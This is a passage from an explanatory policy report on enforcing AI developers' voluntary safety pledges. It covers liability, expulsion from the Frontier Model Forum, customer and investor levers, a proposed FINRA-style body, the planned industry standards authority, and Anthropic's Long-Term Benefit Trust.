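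The worry applies to warnings too. If plaintiffs can use an executive's estimate of the risk of catastrophe to seek a shutdown, other executives may keep their estimates to themselves. Joint promises could also expose companies to competition claims. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that four developers broke competition law by coordinating to slow down AI, at the expense of paying subscribers. If that claim succeeded, companies might hesitate to agree on a pause that each of them considered necessary.

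It is harder to tell how much liability has discouraged AI pledges. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause in February 2026, the month after Senate Bill 53 took effect, but it blamed competition, not the law. Six developers signed the White House accord months after California had begun enforcing their frameworks. Nike's silence was also temporary, and by 2005 it was publishing the names and addresses of more than 700 factories, which made its claims easier to check than before the lawsuit.

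Lawmakers can also require companies to publish what they once disclosed voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 includes a finding that voluntary frameworks had become common but that some developers' reports were neither consistent nor sufficient. A large developer in California can no longer avoid liability by publishing nothing, because that is itself a violation. The exception for honest and reasonable statements gives some protection to a company that tries to be informative but makes a mistake.

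A law that requires a promise without setting its content may produce only a cautious one. A developer could satisfy California's law with a framework full of high thresholds and phrases such as "where appropriate", leaving few commitments it could break. The EU's approach is more resistant to this, because a developer that promises less must still control its risks and show the Commission how. Liability is most likely to discourage promises when the company's own words are the only source of its duty. If the law also sets a minimum standard of conduct, a company gains much less protection by staying silent, and one that already meets the standard has little reason not to say so.

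## What could an AI developer lose for breaking a pledge?

A court can penalise a developer for breaking a promise only if a law gives that promise legal force. A club can expel a member without any such law, but the developer loses something only if membership was worth having.

No developer is known to have been suspended or expelled from any of the main AI pledges. Eight Seoul signatories had not published safety frameworks by December 2025, but nobody had the power to remove them. The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026 have no removal procedure either.

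### What the Frontier Model Forum could take away

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing leading developers have to a trade association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its director listed the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026). Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord but are not members of the Forum.

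To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models. According to the Forum's *Membership*, it must also publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a model's release, and promise to support the Forum financially for at least three years. The published terms do not explain what happens if a member later stops meeting these conditions, for example by abolishing its safety reviews. The Forum's internal rules may allow it to remove a member, but a developer is unlikely to fear a penalty that the Forum has never publicly threatened.

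The members would also have to punish one of their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board with one official from each of the six companies and no independent directors. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year. If the six companies had contributed equally, each would have paid $500,000, which an expelled company would hardly notice saving and the Forum could probably replace.

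Information is the most valuable thing a member of the Frontier Model Forum could lose. In March 2025 the members agreed to warn one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous new capabilities. For example, a criminal might find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets one company's chatbot to help with a cyberattack. The same jailbreak often works on other companies' models, so an early warning lets them block it before the criminal tries it there. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and used what they learned to improve their safeguards.

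An expelled company might not lose this benefit for long, because the Forum plans to test information-sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This makes sense for safety, since the public is better off if every chatbot resists the same attack. But it also means a company could break its promises, leave the Forum and still receive some of the warnings.

### Why six companies would hesitate to expel one

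ICoCA could expel one of its 177 security companies and still cover the other 176. If a code for six AI developers expelled one, it would lose a sixth of its members and perhaps a much larger share of AI users. The remaining five developers would also stop receiving warnings from the expelled company.

An AI developer expelled from a voluntary code would keep its models, staff and customers. It could release its next model immediately, with fewer people checking it. By contrast, a registrar that loses its ICANN accreditation can no longer register .com names in its own right, and a factory excluded under the Bangladesh Accord lost some of its largest buyers.

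Competition law makes expulsion riskier still, because rivals who agree to shut out a competitor may be organising an illegal boycott. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that it was not automatically illegal for a buying cooperative of office-supply shops to expel a member without a hearing. The expulsion would have been more suspicious if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. Six leading AI developers are much more likely to have such power than a group of office-supply shops. They could reduce the risk by publishing clear rules and giving the accused company a hearing, but they might still have to defend the expulsion in court.

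Companies that judge a rival could also gain from expelling it. If Google voted to expel OpenAI for skipping a test, OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Google was protecting the public or trying to take its customers. In another Supreme Court case, decided in 1988, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring lost a lawsuit over a vote on a safety code. They had recruited 230 people to pack the standards meeting, and the vote kept plastic pipes out of the code.

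Bias could also favour the accused company. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $5 billion. All three also rent it computing power. If the Forum's board considered a complaint against Anthropic, three of the five other companies voting could lose money from a penalty that damaged its business.

Elon Musk has proposed that rivals, including several Chinese companies, test one another's models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Competitors have the expertise and a strong incentive to find faults. They would be much better suited to gathering evidence for an independent panel than to deciding the penalty.

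### A threat that nobody believes

Suppose, using invented figures, that six developers have promised to run a joint safety test on every new model. One of them could save $30 million by skipping it, but expulsion from the group would cost it $40 million in lost warnings, sales and reputation. If it expected to be expelled for skipping the test, it would run the test.

But the other five have to be willing to carry out the threat. Expelling the offender would make their own membership more respectable, which is worth $20 million to them. It would also cost them $35 million, made up of $25 million worth of warnings and shared research, $2 million in fees, and $8 million to defend a competition lawsuit. The offender can work this out, so it expects to remain a member and skips the test. In the decision rule for keeping a promise, the loss from expulsion is large but the chance of suffering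 it is close to zero.

Milder penalties can work better because they cost the other members less:

| Penalty | Offender loses | Other five gain | Other five lose | Would they impose it? | Would it prevent the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | $40 million | $20 million | $35 million | No | No |
| Suspending the offender's vote and use of the club's label | $15 million | $10 million | $3 million | Yes | No |
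| Publishing a finding that it broke its promise | $20 million | $12 million | $4 million | Yes | No |
| Suspension and a public finding | $35 million | $22 million | $7 million | Yes | Yes |
| Withdrawing a safety certificate that large customers require | $50 million | $15 million | $5 million | Yes | Yes |

A suspended company in this example would still send and receive warnings about attacks, so suspending it would cost the others little. Suspension alone would not outweigh the $30 million saving, but suspension combined with a public finding would. Losing the certificate would be enough by itself because customers impose most of that loss. The table is based on the assumptions that the others always discover the breach and that the two losses can be added together.

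The five companies might still expel an offender at a loss, to warn everyone else. If that warning were worth another $20 million, their total gain would be $40 million and the threat would become believable. This argument is weaker for a club of six than for an association with hundreds of members, because the club has only five other companies to warn, and each may worry that it will be accused next.

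### Customers, suppliers, insurers and investors

Organizations outside the club could penalize developers in ways the club cannot. Most already have power over developers, but few have agreed to use it when a developer breaks a safety pledge.

| Lever | Who controls it | How much it could hurt | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Public agencies | Moderately, unless other customers follow | Agencies can set conditions and end contracts | A common rule excluding developers that break safety pledges |
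| Corporate purchasing | Banks, software firms and other large customers | Severely if many act together | Individual contracts can include safety terms | A shared certificate that customers require |
| Computing power | Chipmakers, cloud companies and governments | Severely, since it could stop training and use | Suppliers' contracts and government export controls | Cutting off a developer for breaking a pledge |
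| Insurance | Insurers | Moderately for large developers, more for small ones | Some insurers exclude AI risks, and a few tie cover to audits | Making cover depend on keeping a safety pledge |
| Investment | Shareholders and lenders | Severely for a developer that needs new money | Investors can sell, refuse to invest or negotiate conditions | Loans that cost more after a failed safety audit |

Of the things a developer could lose, government business is the easiest to tie to a pledge, because a government can write the pledge into its contracts. For example, a US executive order of July 2025 told agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. A supplier that loses its contract for breaking these terms must also pay to remove its model from the agency's systems. An agency could apply the same penalty to a developer that breaks its own safety framework.

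Losing a government contract over a broken pledge would cost an AI developer fairly little. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic raised more than 400 times that amount when it sold shares in November 2026. The loss would hurt more if it made private customers nervous.

A government can also use its purchasing power to pressure a company to weaken its limits, so a company may risk losing business by keeping them. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court.

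Corporate customers spend far more, but each has little reason to act alone. A bank that has built its software around one developer's model would have to pay to switch, while the safety benefit would go mostly to other people. Private security companies face stronger pressure because customers can ask for ICoCA membership instead of investigating each company themselves. AI developers have no equivalent certificate that many large customers require.

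Losing computing power would be the strongest penalty, since a developer cannot train or run a model without it. But Nvidia would lose a large customer by cutting off a developer, and a cloud company might be left with idle data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with some of the developers that rent their computing power, so a cutoff could look like an attack on a rival. Google designs its own AI chips, so it would be less affected if Nvidia cut it off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the White House accord alongside several of his customers, but the companies did not agree to withhold chips from anyone who broke it.

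Governments can act against a supplier's commercial interests. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), by BBB National Programs, an American organisation that runs self-regulation schemes for business, describes an example. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls after concerns about the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models. It was responding to a possible danger and did not allege a broken pledge. A government could use similar powers to back a safety commitment, but it would first need to find a legal basis.

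Insurers could charge a developer more, or refuse to cover it, if it failed an audit. Since January 2026, standard American policy wording has let insurers exclude generative AI claims from ordinary business liability cover. That makes specialist cover more valuable, and some insurers of AI agents already require safety checks. But the largest developers can pay many claims themselves. A catastrophe might also cause more damage than all insurers together could pay for, as Anthropic has warned its investors, so the premium would not reflect the full harm to the public.

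An AI developer could agree in advance to pay its lenders more interest if it broke a pledge. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed a carbon emissions target. It missed the target for 2023 and had to pay the higher rate. An AI developer could issue a bond whose rate rose if an independent auditor found that it had skipped a promised test. The penalty would be automatic, with no vote by its rivals. But the extra interest would go to bondholders, and a rich developer might treat it as a modest fee for releasing a model early.

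### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body that could eventually control access to the American market. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. Quartz (2026) describes FINRA as a private, industry-funded watchdog overseen by the SEC.

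Hassabis proposed to introduce the AI version in stages:

1. Industry would provide most of the money. The federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let others download and modify their models.
2. The body would decide which models count as frontier models, using tests that it updates regularly.
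3. Developers would voluntarily submit those models for review up to 30 days before release. The review would cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and attempts by a model to deceive people.
4. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before a developer could deploy it in the United States, wherever the developer was based.

A developer could refuse a voluntary review and still sell its model, but in the last stage review would be compulsory, and a developer that failed would lose its American customers. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among leading developers. Government authorization would make this legally safer, since competitors who agree on their own to slow down may face a competition claim.

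Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted stronger powers from the start. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he favoured a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release.

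A voluntary AI body would lack the legal backing that FINRA has. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one available to them, so a firm that FINRA expels must stop that business. The firm is entitled to a hearing and can appeal to the SEC, then to a federal court. Government oversight also gives FINRA some protection from competition lawsuits over its rules.

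FINRA can also expel a firm more easily because it oversees more than 3,000 of them. Expelling one barely reduces its coverage, and the firm's customers can usually move their accounts elsewhere. An AI body with legal powers would still supervise only a few companies. It might hesitate to block a model that hospitals or government offices had come to depend on, even if it clearly had the right to.

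### From federal oversight to self-regulation

By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to start an AI standards body without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

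Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted federal oversight before planning their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first, according to 李's Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

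The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, which could be particularly valuable because a clear rule on when to publish a safety report would have settled much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But the companies had not decided who would have to join or whether the authority would run tests itself. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face the first round of evaluations, although they might later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers. If three companies write the tests, a smaller rival may suspect that they wrote them to suit their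 own models.

The shortlist of scientific advisers raised a similar difficulty. It included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both have the right expertise, but Christiano would need to stay out of any decision about OpenAI. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

Stan also notes that the companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers. As of early December, they had not announced a launch. Without a law, an expelled developer could still sell its models, much as it could after expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted companies to be required to fix problems, and a way to tell people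 outside the company about a failed test.

A voluntary authority could rely partly on existing law for enforcement. Its members could agree in advance that it would publish every failed test and refer uncooperative developers to a regulator. BBB National Programs already refers advertisers that ignore its process to the Federal Trade Commission. In California, the authority could alert the attorney general to a developer that was not following its own safety framework. The authority would then only need to establish the facts, leaving the penalty to an official with the power to impose it.

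### Removing the people in charge

A penalty can also fall on the executives who decided to break the pledge. A chief executive may care more about losing their job than about a fine that shareholders ultimately pay.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 partly to give people without a financial stake in the company power over its board. According to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 share filing, the trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. If Anthropic broke an important safety promise, the trustees could choose directors willing to replace the chief executive. They would not need to persuade competitors, customers or a court.

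The trustees cannot order Anthropic to run a test or pause training. They have to act through directors, who need accurate information and may disagree about whether the company broke its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, and the trust did not prevent it. The trustees may have found the company's reasons persuasive, but the case shows that a safety-minded trust does not necessarily preserve a particular pledge.

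Ordinary shareholders can do even less. Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything outside the trust's control. Investors who thought they had behaved recklessly could sell their shares but not outvote the founders. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. When Anthropic first described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

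Formal power may also fail if too many people depend on the executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure, particularly if employees believed removing a leader would destroy the value of their shares.

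The public has no part in choosing the trustees, who select their own successors under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023. Anthropic set up the trust to promote the long-term benefit of humanity, but gave itself and large, long-standing groups of shareholders the power to enforce the trust's terms. If the trustees ignored a broken promise, a member of the public in Nigeria or Peru could not ask a court to make them act.
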